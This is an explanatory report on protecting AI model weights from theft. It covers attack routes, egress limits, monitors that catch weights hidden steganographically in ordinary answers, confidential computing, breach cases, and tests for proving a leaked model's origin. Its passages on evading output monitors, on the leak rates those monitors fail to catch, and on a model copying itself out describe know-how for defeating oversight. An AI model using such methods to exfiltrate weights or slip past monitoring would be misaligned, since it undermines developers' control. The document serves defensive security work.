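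At $100,000 a day, the six hours and ten minutes of resale cost nearly $26,000. An alert at 02:13 would have left 17 minutes to disable the key before the expensive use began. A decoy key would have raised the alarm at 02:10, on the first check.

The test request is a useful signal, but thieves have changed how they make it. In Brucato's case, they sent an invalid setting. The resulting error showed that the key could reach the model, since a key without permission would have received a different error. Sysdig published a detection rule that looks for the invalid-setting error. A legitimate developer's typo will also trigger the rule, and it misses the more recent method in Datadog's research, a valid request limited to four tokens. Spending alerts will miss that request too, because it costs almost nothing. A better rule would look for the whole sequence, especially from a key that has never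 called a model before.

Only the model log in this example shows what the reseller's customers asked. Brucato found that the software behind one kind of relay, OAI Reverse Proxy, rejects Amazon keys with this logging switched on, so the log may deter some thieves as well as help investigators. But it also stores everything employees ask, including confidential material, so the company should restrict who can read it and delete old entries.

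Disabling the stolen key may not end the theft. Google's investigators found thieves who used one credential to create others, and temporary credentials can keep working after the key that created them is disabled. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts while watching the victim's bill. The company therefore has to search CloudTrail for every account and credential that the stolen key created, including those since deleted, and revoke any that still work. It should also look for signs that the thief copied files, since a key with broad rights could have given access to the storage where the company keeps its own models.

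## Detecting weights on their way out

To recognise a theft of weights in progress, a company has to know where its legitimate copies are, who may read them and how much data normally leaves each place.

### Where the weights sit

A developer usually has many copies of a model. Training software saves the weights at regular intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Finished versions go into central storage, and the inference servers that answer users' requests load copies from there. Some customers and partners also run the model on machines the developer doesn't control.

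| Place | Who or what can read the weights | What the owner can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training software and the engineers who run it | Nearly everything, but huge files move around all day |
| Central storage | Authorised staff, backup software, storage administrators | Every read, if logging is on |
| Researchers' own computers | The researcher, and anyone who steals the computer | Very little |
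| Inference servers | The serving software, and anyone who takes control of a server | Reads at start-up and all outgoing traffic |
| A customer's cloud or a partner's machines | That organisation's staff and suppliers | Whatever the contract and the hardware allow |

A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Someone can carry a laptop out of the building without creating any entry in the network logs. Copies on other organisations' machines are even harder to monitor, and the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu both began with people outside the companies that developed them.

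### RAND's attack routes and security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, in nine groups. Four of the groups are running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, defeating the access controls, and going around them (for instance, by finding a forgotten backup). The other five are attacks specific to AI (such as distillation), eavesdropping, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and the bribery or blackmail of staff. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Strong protection against one group doesn't make up for weak protection against another, because each can be a separate path to the weights.

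RAND also defined five security levels (SL), which later work on the subject has largely adopted:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Copies only on servers, a log that nobody can edit, searches for stray copies |
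| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, approval by several people, software that never hands over the whole file |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

The levels are based on interviews with about 30 experts, not on trials of which measures stop which attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 would keep out everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

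*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, sets out what a developer would have to start building now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND assumed that a leading model has to be available online, whereas the draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally to do AI research. This makes the problem easier, because the laboratory can cut its whole network off from the internet. Inside that network, the draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", smaller networks that each occupy a single building and run only approved software. The draft also counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but it has no measures specific to that threat yet.

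Guarding the weights also leaves some of what a rival would want unprotected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the methods behind a model and covers 44 attack routes. Someone can reveal some of these methods in a brief conversation, which no limit on data transfers will detect.

### Registers, logs and approvals

Detection starts with a register that lists the location, owner, purpose and hash of every authorised copy of the weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. A scheduled scan can then search the company's machines for copies that aren't on the register. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, because rounding the weights to four bits or splitting the file changes the hash. The scan should therefore also flag very large files that nobody can explain.

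At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies, and would require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each new full copy. Some of its experts wanted similarly low numbers for everyone with access to the weights. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical, since researchers need to work with the model. RAND's compromise is to give most researchers an interface that runs their experiments on the weights and returns the results, so even authorised users never get the file.

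An access log that records just an account and a time, as at SL1, says little about whether a read was legitimate, because software often works under a shared account. It is more useful if it also names the person who started the job and the approved task it belongs to. Here is an invented day in the log of a one-terabyte model:

| Time | Who started it | Stated purpose | Data read | Destination |
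|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:20 | Backup software | Nightly backup | 1 TB | A storage account missing from the register |
| 09:00 | Engineer A | Replace a failed server | 1 TB | Inference server |
| 11:30 | Researcher B | Approved fine-tuning task | 1 TB | Training cluster |
| 14:05 | Researcher C | None | 3 GB | Researcher C's workstation |

An alert for large reads would flag the two innocent jobs at 09:00 and 11:30 and miss the suspicious one at 14:05. Comparing each entry with the register picks out the right two entries. At SL4, RAND extends this approach to every communication. Each must match one of a small set of well-understood patterns, and anything else raises an alert until somebody explains it.

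A rule that strict would be unworkable for a million customer accounts, but it can work here because there is much less activity to judge. If a company records 5,000 reads a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, its security staff have five false alarms a day to investigate, and a colleague can usually clear each one up in a few minutes.

An intruder with enough access will try to erase the evidence. RAND proposes sending the logs through a one-way hardware link to a separate network, where nobody on the first network can edit them.

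Two-person approval stops a single employee, or a thief with that employee's password, from acting alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it by splitting the decryption key so that neither person's part works without the other's. But an attacker who controls two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. For changes to the software that handles the weights, RAND therefore recommends a delay of at least 24 hours at SL4, which gives other people time to notice a change approved overnight from two accounts.

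A company can stage thefts of its weights to measure how many it fails to detect. RAND suggests installing a program inside the protected system that constantly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address, and having a team look for more inventive ways to get the weights out. It also suggests putting a decoy copy of the weights on a server that no employee has any reason to use, though many of its experts thought decoys ineffective.

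### Limiting what can leave

An egress limit works even if every alarm fails, because it sets a minimum time for the theft:

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ bits per second

A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them at 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, which may be less time than it takes to reach the person on call. At 10 megabits a second, it takes about nine days.

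But the thief may not need the full terabyte. Models still work well at four bits per weight, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself, so RAND advises assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one. At a tenth of the size, the nine days become 22 hours. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also warns that compression makes theft more feasible, and recommends strict upload limits.

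RAND gives the example of a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour to researchers who run their own code on the weights. That adds up to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of a terabyte. Researchers may find the limit irritating, but most experimental results are small.

Limits on outgoing data, or egress limits, are harder to apply to a public service. RAND's example for SL4 caps all outgoing data at 5% of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 400 tokens a second of uncompressed text, enough for perhaps a dozen conversations at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes flow in and out of their data centres every day. RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits, with some calling them incredibly useful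 and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that both camps have a point, because such limits suit a research cluster far better than a popular chatbot.

Compression can narrow this gap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that text compresses much better than weights do. If a provider can shrink its answers to a tenth of their size, it can cut the limit tenfold without delaying users, and the theft takes almost ten times as long. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would write the full text for the user and send the stronger model only short questions. Thiergart and colleagues propose removing reasoning traces before answers leave the enclave, which also saves bandwidth.

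When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights. The announcement did not give the figure, and without it outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. In their voluntary safety frameworks, developers generally promise more security for more dangerous models, but RAND noted in 2024 that they had not yet defined concrete plans for the security measures.

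### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An inference server has to send responses to outside users, and an attacker who controls the server can use those responses to send out the model's weights. A filter can easily catch the simplest version, which sends the weights as long strings of numbers. A better filter flags text to which a second model assigns low probability.

Neither filter catches an attacker who hides the data in the choice of words. When two words would fit about equally well next, the server can pick the first to send a 0 or the second to send a 1. The answer still reads normally, and whoever receives it can recover the hidden bits. Hiding a message in innocent material is called steganography.

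Rinberg and colleagues detect weight exfiltration by replaying a request on a separate, trusted server and checking whether the first server returned the tokens it should have. A model chooses tokens using random draws that a number called the seed fixes in advance, so the same weights, prompt and seed should produce the same answer. The check takes less server time than writing the answer did, because the trusted server can process all of the finished text at once instead of one token at a time.

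The provider can reduce the work further by checking only a random sample of answers. If it checks 1% of them and the thief alters 1,000, the chance that it checks none of the altered ones is about 1 in 23,000. Moving a terabyte takes far more than 1,000 answers, so the provider will almost certainly check some altered ones, but recognising them is harder.

Even uncompromised servers don't reproduce their own answers perfectly. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. The detector therefore has to tolerate mismatches at these near-ties, and an attacker can hide data there. Near-ties are rare, so the leak slows down. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights and measured a slowdown of more than 200 times on one of the largest. For a one-terabyte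 model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they estimate that the theft would take over 200 days instead of about one. By then, the developer may have found the intruder or replaced the model.

That estimate limits how much can escape without detection, but the provider also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the obvious rule on four models: raise an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' detector classes as dangerous. The rule flagged at least 98% of the innocent streams of answers for every model and missed every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine results over time, so this tested one way to use their detector.

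The replacement adds up weak evidence across answers. An answer counts as suspicious if it contains a mismatch where the leading two tokens were not close. The provider first measures how often this happens on servers it trusts, and sets q slightly above that rate to be safe. The monitor then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 for a suspicious answer and 0 for any other, and λ controls how strongly each answer counts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. Four suspicious answers in a row raise the score from 1 to 915, past the alarm threshold of 200.

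On honest traffic, the multiplier averages no more than 1, since a tenth of 5.5 plus nine-tenths of 0.5 is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in measuring q brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1%. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close", and adjusts λ as it runs.

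The monitor caught every simulated leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can place mismatches where honest ones usually occur. Against this attacker, the monitor caught every leak of 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it caught none at 0.030 bits per token within the test's 250 answers. The false alarm guarantee assumes that the prompts and software stay the same as when the provider measured q, so the provider has to measure q again after a software update.

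At 0.030 bits per token, an attacker would need nearly three years to smuggle out a terabyte, even if the server produced 1,000 gigabytes of text a day and every answer carried hidden data. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in these tests. Checking outputs is therefore a much better defence for weights than for small secrets on the same server.

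### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them, and whoever controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. This is especially useful when a model runs in a customer's cloud or on a partner's machines. In outline, it works like this:

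1. The chip sends the owner a report of its identity and the software it has started, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The owner compares the report with a list of approved software and sends the weights only if it matches.
3. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them inside the protected area.
4. The approved software returns the model's answers and has no function that returns the weights.

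A report that doesn't match is also a warning sign, since someone may have tampered with the machine. The same check makes it harder to install software that hides data in answers.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips and didn't protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues say in a 2026 draft that the chip makers' threat models still exclude physical attacks, which a partner that owns the building and the machine is well placed to attempt. They add that Blackwell, a generation of NVIDIA's AI chips, relies on protection in the computer's main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so the model's owner has to trust a second chip as well.

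Approved software can leak data too. Thiergart and colleagues warn of attacks that combine several permitted operations to extract the weights, which current hardware has no mechanism to prevent. In RAND's example, someone can read every weight by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that reads one at a time.

### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 companies. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission, and it began telling customers the next day. According to 林, the company said in its first statement that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets.

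In a second intrusion, on October 23, attackers breached an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day they reached those machines and ran an unauthorised job. Fireworks said in its revised notice of November 9 that the job "led to additional customer data impact", as quoted by Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the data included billing records and, for a small number of customers, parts of datasets, incomplete model weights, and secrets such as access keys.

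The reports differ on whether the weights were part of a finished model or an early version of an unfinished one. 林 describes them as incomplete, and 杨 describes them as unfinished. A fragment of a finished model might be useless by itself, while an early version might still run.

The first statement came before the second intrusion, so it could have been accurate when Fireworks made it if the attackers got to the weights on October 24. "Detected no access" is also a weaker claim than "there was no access", and how much weaker depends on what the logs covered. 杨 reports that Fireworks has since strengthened its logging and monitoring and preserved the forensic evidence. The company also says it may still find more affected data, so the November list is not final.

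Customers learned within a week that the damage was greater than first reported. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that on November 2 Fireworks reported that attackers had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customer data, and on November 8 it supplied the affected dataset, which contained transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI. Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks on November 3 and deleted its data there the next day, before it knew that any customer data was involved.

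David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. A system that checks only whether a login is valid would have treated this as normal supplier activity. An alert based on the purpose and volume of access would have had a better chance of detecting it.

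Hugging Face, another company that stores other people's models, had an intrusion in July 2026 that reached a limited set of internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, but this does not show whether anyone copied private ones.

A customer that stores a private model with a host depends on the host's logs to learn of a theft. It can reduce that dependence by asking for a real-time copy of every log entry for its weight files, and by deleting versions it no longer needs. It can also keep control of the encryption key, so the host has to request the key each time it loads the model. Each request then appears in the customer's own log, and a request that matches no planned job is a reason to call the host.

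## Proving where a model found in public came from

Storage logs and egress limits do little to stop leaks by people who already have a legitimate copy of a model. Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu both leaked this way, and in each case the first public sign was the model appearing on someone else's website.

### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) identifies the poster only by a username, "llamanon". Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub.

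The model was easy to recognise because the post named it and any approved researcher could compare the files with their own. Meta did not deny the leak, and Boughedda quotes its statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Futurism concludes that the leaker was most likely someone with early access.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites, which could remove a link or a hosted copy. But BitTorrent has no central server to shut down, and anyone with the files could upload them again, as users had already done on GitHub and Hugging Face.

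Miqu appeared in January 2024 without its owner's name, and users noticed it because it was surprisingly good for an anonymous upload. In most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, The Decoder reports. Some users guessed that it came from Mistral. On January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to Dataconomy (2024). He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised (its weights were rounded to save space) and carried a watermark. Mensch commented on the upload page that the poster "might consider attribution", as VentureBeat reported, but did not demand the model's removal.

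Both owners more or less admitted that the model was theirs. When a suspect denies copying, the investigator has to choose a test based on whether they have the weights of the suspect's model or can only send it questions.

### Comparing the weights

An investigator with both sets of weights can start by comparing their hashes, but hashes match only for exact copies, so this would miss a copy with rounded weights, such as Miqu.

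A direct comparison tolerates small changes. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and calculates how closely the two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Two models' weights can be compared using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers in the same proportions and about 0 for unrelated lists. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *HuRef* that later training usually changes the proportions of a model's weights very little. When they trained a model to move away from its original proportions, its performance quickly deteriorated.

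But a thief can change the direction without any training. Each layer of a model calculates thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. If the thief reorders the units and the weights leading into and out of them, the model gives the same answers but its list of weights looks very different. The thief can also multiply one set of weights and undo the change in the next set.

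HuRef gets around this by comparing products of weights in which such changes cancel out. If one weight is 6 and the next is 2, their product is 12. A thief who doubles the first and halves the second still leaves a product of 12. The same works for whole matrices. W_Q and W_K are two matrices in a model's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, and C is any reversible change:

(W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ

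HuRef calculates three products of this kind, called invariants, and gives a similarity score for the two models. A company that wants to keep its weights secret can publish a picture of a dog generated from the invariants, with a cryptographic proof that it made the picture honestly. In a test by Zeng and colleagues, 72 people answered questions about the pictures with 94.74% accuracy. But the image generator sometimes produced similar dogs for dissimilar models, so the pictures are better suited to an initial check than to use as evidence in a lawsuit.

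### Comparing internal activity

Long further training does eventually change the weights a great deal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, therefore compare what two models compute when they read the same text:

1. Both models read the same 200 texts.
2. For each text, the investigator records the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model has computed at a chosen layer.
3. For each model, the investigator makes a table of how similar every pair of texts looks in its hidden states.
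4. A measure called CKA compares the two tables and gives a score from 0 to 1.

With X and Y as the two models' hidden states, and HSIC as a measure of how well two such tables agree, the score is:

CKA = HSIC(X, Y) ÷ √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

The method doesn't depend on the order or number of values in a hidden state, so it also works on a pruned model, one with weights or whole layers removed. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the average score was 0.96 for models derived from Llama 2 7B and 0.24 for unrelated models.

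Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, got much less reassuring results. The table gives their scores for models derived from Llama 2 7B and, in the last row, the average for unrelated pairs from seven other model families:

| What happened to the model | HuRef's invariants | REEF |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 370 million more tokens | 0.994 | 1.000 |
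| Training on 13 billion more tokens | 0.463 | 0.999 |
| Training on 700 billion more tokens | 0.016 | 0.998 |
| Pruning to 2.7 billion weights | 0.572 | 0.631 |
| Pruning to 1.3 billion weights, then more training | 0.289 | 0.573 |
| The same, then tuning on conversations | 0.289 | 0.424 |
| None (average unrelated pair) | 0.003 | 0.728 |

HuRef missed models that had changed a lot. With a threshold of 0.5, it identified 93.9% of the related pairs in the main test and did not label any unrelated pair as related. REEF identified every related pair but also wrongly labelled all 672 unrelated pairs as related. A different threshold would not fix this, since some pruned descendants of Llama 2 scored lower than the average unrelated pair.

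Part of the problem is that 200 texts are too few. Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and random lists of that length have almost nothing in common. In both tables, each text therefore resembles only itself, which makes the tables look alike. When Tang and colleagues compared two sets of random numbers, with 8,192 per text, the score was 0.976. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. Even with the correction, unrelated models averaged 0.646, probably because models trained on similar text learn to represent it similarly. Related models averaged 0.801.

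*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a perfect score for both HuRef and REEF on 48 altered models. The task was easier, though, because the methods only had to pick the closest of several base models, which always included the right one. REEF can do that well and still be useless for deciding whether a suspect model is related to any of the base models.

A model made by merging, which blends the weights of several models, is easier to trace if those models share an architecture. Zhang and colleagues tested a Japanese model merged from three others, and both methods matched it to all three, with scores of at least 0.93.

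Tang and colleagues propose a rival method, TrFP, which measures how much each layer changes the hidden state. It made no mistakes in their main test, but other researchers should repeat that test because implementation can make a large difference. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a direct weight similarity of 0.01 between Code Llama and its parent, Llama 2, while Tang and colleagues report 0.53, a gap that an expert witness would have to explain.

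### Tests that give a p-value

A similarity score doesn't say how often unrelated models would score as high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate this as a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models began training from independent random weights. Their simplest test again uses the arbitrary order of hidden units:

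1. Measure the similarity between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 shuffled scores.
4. See where the original score ranks among all 100.

If the models are independent, the original order is no better than any other, so it has a 1% chance of ranking first. If one model descends from the other, units in matching positions still have similar functions, so the original order easily ranks first. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, checks whether the pairs come in the same order, and combines the results from all layers. It can give much smaller p-values without thousands of shuffles.

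Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, 69 of which were related. For every related pair, the faster version of their test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to store. These pairs included Llemma, which was trained on 700 billion extra tokens and which HuRef scored at only 0.016. The same test linked Miqu to Llama 2 70B, which supports Mensch's account, while Llama 3.1 70B gave a p-value of 0.571, which is not statistically significant.

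The test's mathematical guarantee limits false accusations. It depends only on how the owner trained its own model, so the owner doesn't have to trust the suspect model's developer. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the test misses a copy, and a thief can defeat the test by reordering the copied model's hidden units.

A second test is designed for that case. In many models, each hidden unit depends on two sets of weights that have to stay in the same order. The test matches one model's units to the other's, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were kept when Meta pruned it to make Llama 3.2 3B. On 141 unrelated pairs of models, the results behaved like p-values, but nobody has proved that they always will.

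*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a method for testing whether one model was derived from another. The method starts with the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, which are a small part of the model, and gives a p-value without running either model. On LeaFBench, a collection of models whose origins are known, it identified all derived models at a false positive rate of 1%, while the earlier methods HuRef and REEF identified 94.3% and 63.4%.

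They also tried to defeat their method. They added enough random noise to the token numbers that the model did little better than guessing on a standard exam, but the match remained almost intact. Replacing the whole vocabulary hid the match only temporarily. The test found nothing significant after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, but by 3.3 billion the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

These tests are also getting faster. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) describes one that takes less than 30 seconds on a single graphics card and made no mistakes on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. Ninety unrelated pairs are too few to prove that false alarms are very rare, because a test with a false positive rate of 3% would have about a 6% chance of getting all 90 right.

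Even a very small p-value only rules out independent starting weights. It does not show which model came first, whether both descend from a third, or whether the developer had permission. Models from two developers who never exchanged files would also produce a small p-value if they started from the same random weights, for example because the developers used the same software with the same seed.

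### Secret questions planted before release

The investigator can't use any of these tests on a suspect model that is available only through an API. A developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint before it releases the model. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues (2024) train the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. The owner later asks the suspect model the same question and checks whether the answer matches. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that attackers use the same technique to plant backdoors.

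Suppose the owner plants three questions, and an unrelated model would give each secret answer with a probability of 0.01. If the suspect gives all three, the probability of a coincidence is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The probability that an unrelated model matches all three secret answers is one in a million only if the matches are independent, meaning that matching one answer doesn't make the model more likely to match the others. If all three answers were the same word, a model that often outputs that word might match all three, and the probability could be as high as one in 100. The owner should therefore choose questions and answers that have nothing in common.

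The owner also needs evidence for the figure of 0.01. If it asks the questions 300 times across many unrelated models and gets no match, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The chance of finding at least one accidental match grows with the number of models checked, and is about 1% for 10,000 public models.

Planting more questions means the owner can lose some and still have good evidence. If the owner plants ten and later training erases five, the five remaining matches are still very strong evidence, because an unrelated model would get five or more of the ten right only about once in 41 million tests.

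Before releasing the model, the owner should give an independent party a hash of the list of questions and planted answers. Otherwise, the owner could look for odd answers in the suspect model and claim afterwards to have planted them. Revealing a question in one dispute makes it useless for the next, because anyone with a copy of the model can then block it.

Xu and colleagues planted fingerprints in 11 models and reported that they persisted through further training, but the method was less reliable in later tests. In the 2026 comparison on 48 altered models, it produced the secret answers only 52.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a rival called Chain & Hash. In *CTCC* (2025), further training reduced the success rate to zero on two generations of Llama. The researchers had planted the fingerprint with LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute because it adjusts only a small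 number of added weights, and they suspect that this made the fingerprint easier to lose. Because fingerprints can be lost, a missing one is only weak evidence that a model was not copied.

The percentages also don't show how often an owner would win a dispute, because one surviving answer out of three might not be enough. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) takes the more practical approach of measuring whether a complete check, with the method's own questions and decision rule, identifies the model. The operator of a stolen model can block strange questions or rewrite the model's answers, so a fair test should include those tactics.

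### Tests that need no planted answers

Some models have accidental fingerprints. Zhang and Goldstein describe a 2024 case involving Llama3-V and MiniCPM, a Chinese model that could read rare ancient inscriptions carved on bone. Investigators showed Llama3-V the inscriptions to see whether it would give the same modern characters as MiniCPM. A skill like that is unlikely to arise by chance, but most models have nothing so distinctive.

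Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use ordinary answers to test whether a suspect model is derived from another. They send the same prompts to the suspect, the original and a group of unrelated models, and count how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's. If the suspect matches the original significantly more often than it matches any unrelated model, the test classifies it as derived from the original. For example, if the suspect matched the original on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 450, the gap would be more than seven times the typical random error.

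In a large set of model pairs, the test found over 80% of the derived models, and over 90% of the models it flagged were derived. That is accurate enough for choosing which models to examine more closely, but up to one in ten flags would be wrong. That error rate could be much higher in practice, because most models an owner checks will not be derived from the owner's model.

Output comparisons are also less reliable for heavily retrained models. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's output probabilities differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' did. Pruning and merging can change a model's choice of tokens. Popular models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, so the unrelated models in the comparison should be as similar to the suspect as possible in age, size and purpose.

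*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) uses the order of the original model's training data to test whether a suspect model came from it. Models tend to memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. The owner measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a large sample of the training data, then checks whether the probabilities rise with the texts' positions in the training order. If the owner shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's probabilities don't depend on that order, even if it trained on the same texts, so the test gives a valid p-value.

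The researchers tried this on more than 40 models made by further training Pythia and OLMo, two open families whose training order is public. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. A second version of the test needs only text generated by the suspect model. It needs several hundred thousand tokens, but a few hundred can be enough if the owner repeats the last part of the original training with the data in a different order.

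The main practical obstacle is that the first version needs probabilities for whole passages, which many APIs no longer reveal. Further training, pruning or merging may also weaken the signal by making the model retain less of the original texts. Even so, when an owner has kept its training records, this method gives stronger evidence than similar answers do, because there is no innocent explanation for a model that reflects the order of somebody else's training data.

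### Copies marked for each recipient

A fingerprint shared by every copy shows whose model has leaked but not who leaked it. To find out who did, the owner can plant a different combination of answers to secret questions in each recipient's copy. Ten questions with two possible answers each give 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, enough for 1,000 recipients.

If further training erases two of the answers, up to four recipients could match the remaining eight. The owner should therefore plant more questions than the minimum needed to tell recipients apart, and choose combinations of answers that differ in many places.

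Recipients can also work together to find the marks by comparing their files, because the weights differ only where the marks are. If they merge their copies, the result may give some answers from each. Special codes can still point to at least one of the group, but they need many more marks. Training each copy slightly differently in other ways is simpler and makes the marks harder to pick out.

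Even a perfect mark shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. The recipient may have leaked it, or a thief may have taken it from the recipient's computers. The owner needs the recipient's access logs to tell which happened. Mensch said that the leaked Miqu file had a watermark and that a customer's employee was responsible, but he did not say whether the watermark had revealed this.

### Copied weights or copied answers

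Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of the original because it began from its own random weights. A negative result from their test therefore rules out copying of the file but not unauthorised distillation.

If a model gives the planted answer to a planted question, that also suggests its weights were copied, because someone collecting answers for distillation would have no reason to ask that question. Tests based on ordinary answers may be positive whether the weights were copied or the model was distilled.

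In the REEF paper, Zhang and colleagues tested FuseLLM, a model that started from Llama 2 and also learned from the output probabilities of OpenLLaMA and MPT. FuseLLM's similarity score was 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and they counted all three as correct identifications. But unrelated pairs of models averaged 0.728 in Tang and colleagues' tests, so the two lower scores are not evidence of any relationship, let alone distillation.

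A provider can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking its answers. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this preference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting green tokens. Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same preference.

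To test a suspect model, the provider counts the green tokens in its output. An unrelated model should produce them half the time. If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green, the excess is four times the typical random error, and an unrelated model would have about a one in 30,000 chance of producing at least that many. As with planted questions, this calculation assumes that the results are independent, so the provider should count a repeated phrase only once. It should also leave out text that the suspect model has copied from a watermarked prompt.

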